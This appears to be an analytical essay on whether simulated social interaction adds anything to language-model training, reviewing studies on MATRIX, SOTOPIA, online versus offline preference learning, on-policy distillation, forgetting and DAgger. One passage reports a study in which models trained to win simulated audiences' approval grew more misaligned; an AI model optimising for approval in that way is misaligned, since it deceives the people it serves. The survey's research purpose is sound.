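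When a user asks how to rob a bank, for example, the model drafts an answer, and MATRIX breaks it into steps for a simulated user to carry out. The simulated user walks into the bank with a gun, a member of staff secretly sets off an alarm, and the police arrive. A scene has at most four roles and twelve interactions. After each plausible action, the modulator records a critique of the harm that action could do. The model then reads a summary of the scene, criticises its draft and writes a new answer. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these new answers with standard SFT to avoid running a simulation for every future question.

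The MATRIX paper compares its fine-tuned model with one fine-tuned on the output of Constitutional AI's critique-and-revision method. GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred the MATRIX-trained model's answers in 76% to 90% of cases across four sets of test questions. This is good evidence that the simulated scenes improved the training data.

The MATRIX comparison is weaker evidence that the interaction was responsible. In the published example, the comparison model was told only to rewrite its answer without anything harmful, and it still gave advice on how to commit a crime. The simulated scene from MATRIX led to a critique of that particular request. A developer could have asked the comparison model who might be hurt and how, without simulating any characters.

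The theory behind MATRIX supports this reading because its proof does not require the critiques to come from an interaction. The proof shows that, under certain assumptions, a set of critiques written for the question at hand does at least as well as one fixed critique if √ξ < 1 − √(1 − e^(−λ)). Here ξ is the highest rate at which the fixed critique leads to a harmless and helpful answer, and λ limits how unstable the process of writing critiques can be. With λ = 0.1, the condition holds if ξ is below about 48%. The main assumption is that all the critiques together work at least as well as any one of them.

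The share of harmless answers rose with the number of roles and interactions, but each extra plausible action also produces another critique, so the model had more advice to use. A fine-tuning result supports the simulation more directly. A model fine-tuned on safe and helpful answers beat the original model in 85% of comparisons, and adding the simulated scenes to the training data raised this to 93%. Part of this gain may have come from the larger amount of training text.

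The researchers say that MATRIX creates no new knowledge and instead activates the model's existing knowledge of social norms. This is fully consistent with the deflationary argument, according to which the simulation is an elaborate prompt that gets the model to write out this knowledge, and SFT then makes the resulting behaviour the default.

### Scripts and real exchanges

A developer who wants conversations for training could ask one model to write them in full. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared this approach with having two models talk to each other, using scenarios from SOTOPIA. In *script* mode, one model was given both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation. In *agents* mode, two models took turns, each given only its own character's goals and secrets. In a third mode, two models took turns but each was also given the other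 character's goals and secrets.

Scripted characters reached their goals more often than the separate agents did, as rated by GPT-4, and human judges found the scripted conversations more natural. The separate agents were wordy and repetitive.

The third mode, in which agents could read each other's secrets, helps to explain why. When two strangers had to find out whether they had a friend in common, these agents did about as well as the scripts, so the scripts' advantage in that task came from what the writer knew. In a bargaining task, the same knowledge was not enough to match the scripts. Scripted buyers and sellers reached a deal 94% of the time and separate agents 30%, apparently because a single writer tends to make both sides agreeable.

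Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts, cut into single turns, and tested it in agents mode again. It made deals 93% of the time, which they attribute to an agreeable style rather than better negotiation. It barely improved at finding the common friend. In the scripts, a character named that friend 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for separate agents. The model writing the scripts had access to the answer, so its characters could "guess" it immediately. The fine-tuned model copied these early guesses without the information that made them correct.

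The same problem can arise with Mia and Tom. Suppose Tom has agreed to the announcement in half of the scenarios, but nothing in the assistant's prompt shows which half. A scriptwriter who knows makes the assistant ask about consent only when Tom has not agreed. The assistant's visible context is the same in every script, so SFT teaches the model to ask at random, half of the time. In half of the cases where Tom has not agreed, the model will write the update without asking. Filtering the scripts by outcome cannot fix this, because they all end well.

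Two separate models cannot produce this error, because the assistant's words cannot depend on what only Tom knows until he reveals it. This is the most precise benefit of interaction among the systems discussed so far, but it is still a benefit to the data. A careful writer could do the same by writing each character's lines using only what that character knows, and running two agents is a convenient way to enforce that rule. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned only on the scripts, so their results do not show whether models learn better from such exchanges.

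### Text that nobody would otherwise have written

Defenders of simulated interaction can accept that an update depends only on the data and still maintain that interaction matters because it changes the data. A partner's unexpected reply puts the speaker in a new situation, the speaker's answer changes the partner's situation in turn, and after several turns the conversation may be one that no author would have planned. If so, a developer without the simulation would not have had the same dataset. Researchers can test this claim by comparing datasets produced with and without interaction.

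Tang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation*, ran such a test on a larger successor to MATRIX. They created 1,000 agents from real profiles on the social network X, let them pursue their goals and communicate, and had a model write user questions based on the situations that arose. They also generated questions from agents that did not communicate and from agents that communicated at random.

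| Communication between agents | Diversity of the questions | Realism (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.609 | 3.04 |
| Random | 0.621 | 3.09 |
| Mainly between agents with similar profiles | 0.666 | 3.27 |

Communication changed the data modestly. Random communication produced only about a fifth of each gain, so most of the benefit came from choosing who talked to whom. The realism scores deserve some caution because the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ran the simulation and scored it.

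Tang, Pang and colleagues used conventional training methods, SFT and then DPO, on the questions and matching answers. Llama-3-8B trained on 20,000 of these pairs slightly outscored Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two tests of general helpfulness, although Meta had used more than 10 million.

Since 2025, simulated conversations have become a common source of training data, especially for assistants that use software tools on a customer's behalf. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses models to draw up a verified plan of a task, then simulates a conversation between a person and an assistant to fill in the details. Models trained on this data outperformed GPT-4o on two tests of tool use. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses dialogues between models to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three standard methods: supervised fine-tuning,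 the preference method KTO and the reinforcement learning method PPO.

Other developers are trying to do without the interaction. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ToolACE-MT* that having several models converse turn by turn is expensive. Their method instead drafts the whole conversation, refines the draft repeatedly and checks it at the end. If data made this way trains equally good models, that would strongly support the deflationary argument, at least for tool use.

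Simulated interaction can also put unwanted behaviour into the data. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. One of their methods was rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on the more successful attempts. The models learned whatever won over the audience, and misaligned behaviour increased in nine out of ten cases.

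A formal argument also favours separate agents. *SPASM* (2026) proves that, with the same underlying model, a developer who uses separate settings for each role can do anything that is possible when generating a dialogue in one go, by making the settings identical. The reverse is not true. Separate roles therefore give the developer more control, but the paper adds that this does not show that the data is better.

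Recent measurements suggest that simulated exchanges are not varied enough to support the defenders' reply. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026), two agents played a doctor and a patient. Real consultations averaged 34 turns, with a standard deviation of 12.3. The simulated ones averaged 42, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 that hardly changed as the number of dialogues grew from 256 to 9,714.

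*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether simulated people react to each other. It compares human emotional-support chats with synthetic counselling dialogues, some generated by two agents and some by one model in a single pass. The client's sentiment never changed in 43.7% of the conversations in the main two-agent set, compared with 0.4% in the single-pass set and 0.8% in the human chats. The single-pass dialogues were nearly twice as long as the two-agent ones, which gave sentiment more time to change, but sentiment also changed twice as often from one client turn to the next.

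Gong and colleagues also measured how much the counsellor's behaviour helps predict the client's next emotional state, given the client's current one. They used the *conditional mutual information* I(X; Y_next | Y_now), where X is the counsellor's strategy or emotion and Y is the client's level of distress. They corrected it for the stage of the conversation, because two speakers following the same plan can appear to respond to each other when they do not. For the counsellor's emotion, all eight synthetic datasets scored significantly lower than the human chats. Two-agent systems often followed a shared schedule instead of adapting turn by turn.

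Explicitly instructing models to respond more closely to the other speaker helped little. When GPT-4o wrote whole dialogues in a single pass, the measure for emotion rose from 0.001 to 0.002 bits, compared with 0.019 in the human chats. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro closed less than 15% of the gap. Gong and colleagues did not train models on these dialogues, so the effect of the missing responsiveness on training is unknown. But if simulated interaction is supposed to be valuable because of the partner's reactions, the datasets they examined contain much less of that responsiveness than human conversation does.

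## Training on the model's own outputs

In Stable Alignment, LLaMA 7B learned from other models' answers and never received feedback on its own answers. A defender of simulated interaction can accept the deflationary argument for systems like this, but reply that interaction helps when the model being trained produces the responses. The model then learns from what it would write to Mia, including its mistakes, rather than from what GPT-4 would have written.

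A test of this reply must keep the training loss the same and change only the source of the responses. Several groups have run such tests, mostly with single prompts and answers and no simulated people.

### The same loss with two sources of data

The most thorough comparison comes from Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss, a close relative of DPO. With β and m (the model's movement towards the chosen response) defined as for DPO, the loss for each pair is

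(βm − ½)²

The IPO loss reaches zero when the gap m between two responses is 1/(2β), so IPO widens the gap to that size and then stops, whereas DPO keeps widening it. With β = 0.1, the default in these experiments, the target is m = 5.

The data came from four public collections of prompts with paired responses: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness sets, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A "golden" model with 11 billion parameters relabelled every pair and stood in for human raters. The trained models had 770 million parameters.

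The offline models trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In online training, the current model generated two new responses to each prompt, and a smaller preference model chose between them. That preference model was trained on the same relabelled pairs, so online training added no information about the golden model's preferences.

Tang and colleagues compared models at equal distance from the starting model, because a model that has moved further has had more opportunity to improve. They measured distance by the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log[π(y)/π_start(y)] over the trained model's responses. If the assistant in the running example goes from asking about consent 20% of the time to asking 50% of the time, the distance is 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.22. They measured quality by how often the golden model preferred a model's response to that of a fixed, strong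 baseline.

Online training generally won more often at the same distance, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning doesn't explain online training's advantage, since the researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method.

This result matters for simulations that use only information the model already has, which is how the MATRIX researchers described theirs. The online judge had no information that the offline data lacked, but training still improved when the judge evaluated the model's current responses.

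### Replaying and shuffling the online data

Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from an online run, 4,000 batches of 32, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on them. With the pairs in their original order, the copy's training statistics stayed within about 0.1% of the online run's for most of training and diverged slightly towards the end. The finished model performed about equally well. But losing one or two batches, or splitting the same text into different tokens, made the learning curves diverge sharply.

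So the same-replay sense of "reduces" holds in practice as well as in theory, since the model received nothing from the online run except the data.

Next, the researchers trained the copy on the same saved pairs in random order. It did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to online performance. The researchers noticed no harm from slight shuffling, but performance fell once they shuffled the pairs enough.

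The order matters because the model changes during training. A pair from step 3,000 compares two responses that the model might well write at that step but would hardly ever write at step 10. The original order keeps each pair close to the model's current behaviour, and the results with slight shuffling suggest that the match doesn't need to be exact.

This counts against reduction in the same-result sense. Even a developer who had the saved pairs in advance would lose most of online training's advantage if they didn't keep the pairs in order. The experiment can't rule out that a better-designed dataset would match online training, but it rules out the idea that online training does better only because it covers a wider range of responses.

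How much the order matters also depends on the loss. When the researchers ran plain SFT on the better response in each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. Shuffled data also came closer to online performance on two of the three tasks tested as the models grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The gap narrowed more slowly for the original offline data. Large models may therefore be less sensitive to the order, but they would still need responses that only an online run produces.

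### Why a stronger model's answers did not help

A model's own outputs seem to be useful for more than their quality, because a fixed set of answers from a better model did not work as well in an experiment by Tang and colleagues. They generated both responses to every prompt with the finished online model, labelled them with the golden model, and trained offline on the result. The trained model improved only slightly on the starting model and stayed far below the model that had generated its data. The theory behind these losses predicts that the trained model will be better than the one that generated the data, but it assumes that the generating model gives every possible response some probability, and real models concentrate their probability on a few.

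Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model. Making the two responses more different in quality did not help by itself.

The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the assistant's 20% chance of asking about consent is split between a plain question (19.8%) and two more tactful versions that a stronger model would use (0.1% each). When each response has its own score, log π(c) − log π(d) is the difference between the scores of c and d. IPO raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected response's score by the same amount and doesn't change any other score. At the target of m = 5, both scores have moved by 2.5.

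| Training pair (chosen over rejected) | Usual source of the two responses | Chance of writing the update after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 80% |
| One tactful question over the other | Both from the stronger model | 79% |
| A tactful question over the update | One from each model | 24% |
| The plain question over the update | Both from the assistant itself | 3% |

If all the pairs come from the stronger model, the assistant learns which of two tactful questions is better but keeps writing the update. In a real network the scores share parameters, so this training might also make the assistant somewhat less likely to write the update, but the loss doesn't require this.

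Tang and colleagues found a similar split between judging and writing. When the models judged responses in the fixed dataset, the offline models picked the better response 60% to 70% of the time, while the online models did no better than guessing. But the online models wrote better responses than the offline models did.

Newer models are also sensitive to the source of their training pairs. *CroCo* (2026), a method for improving models across languages, used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B on its own generated pairs, and the model came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. When the pairs came from another model, aya-3B, and everything else stayed the same, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often close to zero. Yet aya-3B came out ahead in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own pairs, so those pairs were not simply bad.

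### Own outputs and forgetting

Fine-tuning on one task often damages a model's other abilities, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*. For example, training an assistant to respect Tom's privacy could make it worse at arithmetic or at refusing dangerous requests.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions and solving an arithmetic puzzle. They compared SFT with two RL methods, REINFORCE and GRPO. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method, while GRPO compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The SFT data consisted of correct answers from a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. For each method, they measured the gain on the trained task and the average change in performance on other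 tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, show the gain on the trained task first and the change on other tasks second:

| Trained task | SFT on the larger model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
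| Arithmetic puzzle | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

SFT on the arithmetic puzzle severely damaged the same model's ordinary conversation. Its win rate against GPT-4 on a chat test fell from 41.6% before training to 0%, whereas after RL it was 42.0%.

SFT and RL differ in more than their data, so the researchers looked for other explanations. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the initial model, but removing the penalty made little difference in most cases. Models trained with REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's comparison between responses, also forgot little, although they learned less.

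The most informative test used plain SFT on correct answers throughout and varied only which model wrote them and when. Answers from the larger model caused severe forgetting, and so did answers from the initial version of the model being trained. In the general-knowledge task, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own initial answers and 28.9 after training on the larger model's. But when Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, they forgot little or nothing and were at least about as accurate as with ordinary SFT.

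Developers therefore need to generate new data with the current model as training proceeds, though not at every step. A developer who records a thousand conversations between Mia and the initial assistant, then trains on them for a week, would miss most of this benefit.

Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run. These models learned slightly less than the models trained with GRPO and forgot only slightly more. As in the replay experiment, training again on data from an online run gave much of the same benefit, even with a simpler loss.

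### A fixed dataset that did better than reinforcement learning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that training on a model's own outputs causes less forgetting because it finds a solution close to the starting model, and that any other method of finding such a solution should work too. This explanation partly favours the deflationary side, whereas the reply so far treats the model's own outputs as valuable in themselves.

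They began by separating two features of RL. It trains on the model's own responses, and it pushes down the bad ones. On a science task, they compared all four combinations:

| | Pushes down wrong answers | Uses correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | GRPO | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 |
| Answers from outside | SimPO, a preference method | SFT |

Both methods in the top row kept more of the model's earlier abilities and reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. REINFORCE with these rewards amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers generated throughout training, so lowering the probability of wrong answers did not cause these advantages.

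Across many training runs, the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. This divergence was measured between the starting and trained models and averaged over the starting model's responses. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models.

The image experiment tested this directly by training a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any label of the same parity as the digit counted as correct. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1". These labels were correct but differed greatly from the outputs of the starting network, which spread its probability over all the even or odd labels. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the correct labelling closest to the starting network by taking its probabilities, removing the wrong labels and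 rescaling the rest to sum to one. The network forgot less after SFT on this "oracle" dataset than after RL at the same accuracy.

Here the reduction holds in the same-result sense. The researchers could calculate the oracle labels before fine-tuning began, and training on the fixed dataset worked better than online training. In the same experiment, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched that network, but producing those outputs required an RL run first.

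For language, the obvious counterpart to the oracle recipe is to sample answers from the starting model and keep the correct ones. *RL's Razor* proves that, among distributions in which every answer is correct, this filtering gives the one closest to the starting model. But Chen and colleagues did essentially this with the starting model's answers, and their models forgot a great deal.

One possible reason is that ten digit labels can represent a whole distribution, whereas five sampled texts per prompt represent very little of what a language model might write. SFT may therefore teach the model those particular texts. Neither paper tests this explanation.

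The KL account has other gaps. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. Some models trained on their own initial answers stayed closer to the starting model than those trained on the larger model's answers, but forgot more. Chen and colleagues also ran a simplified simulation in which RL began to cause forgetting once the new task was far enough from the starting distribution. Closeness to the starting model is probably part of the explanation but can't be all of it.

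### On-policy distillation

Much of the work from 2026 distinguishes the source of the training text from the source of the training signal. Distillation usually means SFT on text from another model, the *teacher*. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes *on-policy distillation* as a method in which the model being trained, the *student*, writes the response and the teacher guides it along the way. In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026), the defining feature is that the student's own text creates the situations in which the teacher is consulted.

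In the most common version, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), both models give a probability to each word piece, or *token*, that the student has just written. The weight on that token is

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

A token gets a positive weight if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and a negative weight if it assigns a lower one. The update is again a weighted sum of ∇ log π terms, so it has the same form as a policy gradient.

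Suppose a teacher asks about Tom's consent 80% of the time and the assistant asks 20% of the time. If each reply is treated as a single token, asking has a weight of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 and writing the update instead has a weight of −1.39. The expected push on the score for asking is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.39 + 1.39) ≈ +0.44. In a real reply, every token would have its own weight, which would give the assistant much more detailed guidance than a single rating for the conversation.

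The teacher can be the same model as the student, as in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026). Only the teacher's prompt included an expert's example answer to the question. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of cases without the example and 100% with it. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the student's own attempts.

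Models trained with this method learned new tasks better than models trained with SFT on the same examples, and forgot much less. When the researchers trained one model on three skills in sequence, it kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with SFT each skill declined as soon as training on another began. This may be partly because the teacher stayed closer to the original model (a KL divergence of 0.68) than the SFT model did (1.26).

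Here the developer starts with an ordinary fixed dataset of demonstrations and still gets the benefit of training on the model's own outputs, because the model learns to apply what the demonstrations teach in situations its own outputs create. No conversation partner is involved.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a similar method, on-policy distillation, with SFT on successful answers written by the self-teacher. On a coding benchmark, the student learned significantly less from SFT and forgot more. The two methods also used different losses, so the comparison isolates the effect of who wrote the answers less well than Tang and colleagues' does, but the result agrees with theirs.

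One weakness of on-policy distillation is that the teacher has to guide the student from text that may already contain mistakes. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) notes that a teacher that can solve a problem from the beginning may not be able to guide a student who has started badly. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which tested on-policy self-distillation over a series of tasks, calls the method's training signal "powerful yet fragile".

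### A social test with a different result

SOTOPIA-π offers a more relevant comparison because its training data were simulated social conversations. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on its own highly rated conversations, on GPT-4's, or on GPT-4's followed by its own. They tested each model in conversation with the same partner, GPT-3.5. The scores are again for reaching the characters' goals, out of 10. The two columns for hard tasks cover 28 conversations per model.

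| Training of Mistral-7B | GPT-4's rating, all tasks | GPT-4's rating, hard tasks | Human rating, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.07 | 3.25 | 2.89 |
| Own filtered conversations | 5.83 | 3.96 | 3.32 |
| GPT-4's filtered conversations | 7.27 | 4.82 | 3.55 |
| GPT-4's, then its own | 7.62 | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| (GPT-4 itself, for comparison) | 7.62 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

On all tasks, training the model to imitate GPT-4 improved the score by 2.20 points, while training it on its own conversations improved the score by 0.76 points. If only the source of the responses mattered, training on its own conversations should have produced the larger improvement.

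The comparison is uncontrolled. GPT-4 played both characters in its conversations, so the partner changed along with the speaker. The researchers also filtered the two sets differently, keeping only the top 20% of Mistral's conversations for each task, and trained for 20 passes on GPT-4's data but 5 on Mistral's. Still, the difference is large enough to make it hard to argue that a weak model's own conversations are generally better training material.

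An obvious explanation is that filtering can only select from what the model already does. If the assistant never asked about Tom's consent, recording more of its conversations would not produce an example of the question, but a stronger model's conversations could supply one. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about online preference training. They see it mainly as reshaping existing behaviour, because it is limited by what the learner produces.

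Training the model on its own conversations helped more after it had learned to imitate GPT-4, adding 0.35 points on all tasks and 0.89 on the hard ones. When the order was reversed, the model scored 3.92 on the hard tasks, below the 4.82 it scored after training on GPT-4's conversations alone. This is only weak evidence because it comes from 28 conversations.

For preference training, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained models in two rounds with every combination of their own responses and outside responses. Llama-3 always did better with its own. But the paper concludes that outside responses are more effective early in training, when the model is still acquiring the preferences, than later. Even in *Retaining by Doing*, SFT on the larger model's answers produced the largest gain in following instructions, though it harmed performance elsewhere.

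The social results are less certain because GPT-4 rated Mistral higher than people did, and the gap grew with training. It was 0.36 points without training, 0.64 after training Mistral on its own conversations, 1.27 after training it to imitate GPT-4, and 1.42 after both. When GPT-4 rated itself, the gap was 0.64 points.

The advantage of training on GPT-4's conversations over the model's own is much smaller when people do the judging. Training on GPT-4's conversations added 0.66 points, and training on the model's own added 0.43. The human sample is too small to settle the question. For example, the improvement from adding the model's own conversations after GPT-4's was not statistically significant.

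Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 49.2 to 43.5 after training on its own conversations, but only to 47.5 after training to copy GPT-4. This also fits Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which data from the initial model did not protect against forgetting.

Wang and colleagues collected the conversations once, before updating the model, so SOTOPIA-π provides evidence about training offline on a model's own data but little about online training. In preliminary experiments, repeated rounds with a rising quality threshold produced only a marginal improvement. Later work has gone further with repeated rounds against simulated users.

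### The same advantage without a simulated partner

The evidence for the reply is strongest where training is online, and online training does not need a social simulation. Lanchantin and colleagues showed this in the experiment that varied how often the data-generating model was refreshed. Their instruction-following prompts were the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each one several times, and no real or simulated user replied. A reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst.

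| Refreshing of the model that writes the answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions | Accuracy on Math500, a mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never (offline) | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every update (online) | 83.1% | 58.7% |

The mathematics training prompts were problems with known answers, and refreshing the data every 100 updates already gave 58.9%. As in the shuffling experiment and *Retaining by Doing*, the data only had to be roughly current.

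All the answers in this experiment, including those in the offline condition, came from the model being trained or an earlier version of it. The improvement from 53.2% to 83.1% therefore came from keeping the data up to date. A developer could have obtained the same improvement with a list of prompts, a reward model and a standard preference loss.

The reply therefore works if "ordinary training" means training on a dataset prepared in advance, but it does not distinguish social simulation from other training methods. Stable Alignment simulated a hundred agents but used none of the trained model's own answers. Lanchantin and colleagues used only the model's own answers, without simulating any agents.

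To attribute an improvement to the simulated partner, researchers would have to train the model online in both conditions and vary only whether anyone responds to it. The partner's responses could matter because each one depends on what the model has just written, so the model's errors can build up over later turns.

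## Situations created by the model's own earlier turns

A second reply to the deflationary argument is that what an assistant writes in a conversation affects what the other person writes next, so the assistant has to deal with situations that its own behaviour has created. Transcripts of an expert at work contain only the situations the expert gets into, so they don't show a less careful model how to recover from the other situations it gets into.

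Suppose an expert always asks whether Tom has agreed before announcing his medical leave. Transcripts of this expert would never include a complaint from Tom, because the expert never gives him a reason to complain. After SFT on them, the assistant asks about consent 90% of the time and writes the announcement without asking the other 10%. Tom then complains, and the assistant has to answer a message unlike any in its fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues separate how often a model reaches a situation from how likely it is to act well once there. In this example, SFT has cut the share of conversations that reach the complaint from 80% to 10%. But it hasn't trained the assistant to answer the complaint, so the assistant's chance of repairing the harm is probably still about 30%.

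This matters little when each conversation has only one decision. The average final rating is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.15 ≈ 0.77, and it would rise only to 0.81 if the assistant always repaired the harm. Longer conversations give the assistant more chances to slip. If it slips on 10% of turns, about 65% of ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.9¹⁰) leave the recorded situations at least once, and an average of 3.5 of the ten turns come after a slip.

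The single-prompt experiments on a model's own outputs could not test this, because the model wrote the responses but had no influence on the prompts. Who wrote the conversation so far and who wrote the response are separate choices:

| Method | Who wrote the assistant's earlier turns | Who wrote the response used for training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert transcripts | The expert | The expert |
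| Online training on recorded conversations | Whoever was recorded | The model |
| DAgger (explained below) | Mostly the model | The expert |
| RL on complete rollouts | The model | The model |

### How mistakes multiply

The standard analysis comes from robotics and game playing, where researchers call SFT on an expert's recorded actions *behaviour cloning*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a task of T turns, each of which can cost between 0 and 1. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε per turn in the situations the expert reaches, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

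T²ε

One factor of T arises because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and the other because it may get every remaining turn wrong after that. With a 1% chance of a mistake on each turn, an average of 0.44 turns come after the first mistake in a ten-turn conversation and 1.79 in a twenty-turn one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that average.

The bound is tight, meaning that some problems are this bad. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous item. A model that errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item would make one mistake in 100 steps on average. By their formula, it can make about 29 in the same 100 steps when it has to rely on its own previous answers.

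Their remedy is *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's transcripts.
2. Run that policy and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again and return to step 2.

In the early rounds, the expert can take some of the turns so that a poor policy does not waste the whole run. The excess cost is then at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it.

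The value of u depends on whether recovery is possible. Writing the update would lower the final rating by 0.84 − 0.5 = 0.34 if an expert could always repair the harm to Tom, and by the full 0.84 if nobody could. In a long task where one mistake ruins everything that follows, u grows with T and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. This limits the reply, because nobody can make colleagues forget about Tom's illness once they have read about it.

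DAgger is a reduction in the technical sense because it solves an interactive problem by solving a series of supervised ones. Every round uses an ordinary loss, so the updates have the same form as in SFT, and a developer could replay the saved data. But Ross and colleagues point out that the inputs depend on the policy, which breaks the usual assumption that training examples come from one fixed source. A developer can't build the second round's dataset without first running the policy from the first round, and for a conversation, someone also has to play Mia and Tom during that run.

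### Tests with language models

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied DAgger to models that fix software bugs over many turns of searching files, running commands and editing code. These models interact with a computer system, not a social partner, so the result bears only indirectly on social training. At each turn, the system carried out either the student's action or that of a 30-billion-parameter teacher, chosen at random, and the teacher's action was chosen less often as training went on. The student always trained on what the teacher would have done, with the same loss as SFT.

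| Training | Bugs fixed, 4B student | Bugs fixed, 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| SFT on the teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The researchers also measured the KL divergence between the smaller student's choices and the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. During SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126, although the student was still training on good transcripts. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. SFT used only runs that passed the software's tests, so the methods differed in filtering as well as in whose situations they covered. Even so, one would expect the rise during SFT if the transcripts had stopped covering the situations the student reached.

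*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler procedure that needs only one round of data collection. The student starts a task, and an expert model takes over after a random number of turns, up to 30. In one run the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it. The researchers kept the successful runs, masked the student's turns and ran SFT on the expert's. This raised the share of bugs fixed by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with training on complete expert runs.

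Lauffer and colleagues also found that SFT on runs written entirely by the student could make it significantly worse, even when the runs had succeeded. The student tended to fall into loops, such as reading the same file repeatedly, and training reinforced them. So at least in this task, it helped to train the student on situations it had created, but not on its own actions in them. In the single-prompt results, by contrast, a model's own responses usually helped.

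Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test using conversations in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*. They came close to varying only whether anyone reacts to the model's responses, by training Gemma-3-4B with RL either on fixed conversation histories or in live conversations with a simulated user. The tasks were tutoring a student in mathematics and helping a user edit a document. BLEU measures how closely the edited document matches a target text.

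| Training | Tutoring, accuracy | Editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| RL on fixed histories | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| RL with a simulated user, prompted only | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| RL with a simulated user, fine-tuned for the role | 91.5% | 34.6 |

For tutoring, Wang and colleagues give an explanation similar to the case of Tom's complaint. A tutor makes a small error, and a real student objects or gets confused. Histories from expert tutoring contain no such objection, so a tutor trained on them has never practised correcting itself. The gain from 85.0% to 89.3% fits this explanation but is weak evidence alone, because the second figure varied by 3.4 points across three training runs.

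The editing result points the other way, because practice with the prompted simulator left the model worse than no training at all. The researchers blame simulated users who accept bad edits. They prove that a simulator's errors add up in the same way as a policy's. If δᵢ measures how far the simulated reply differs from a real one at turn i, counting from 0, the gap between the simulated and real results is at most

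R × Σ (T − i) δᵢ

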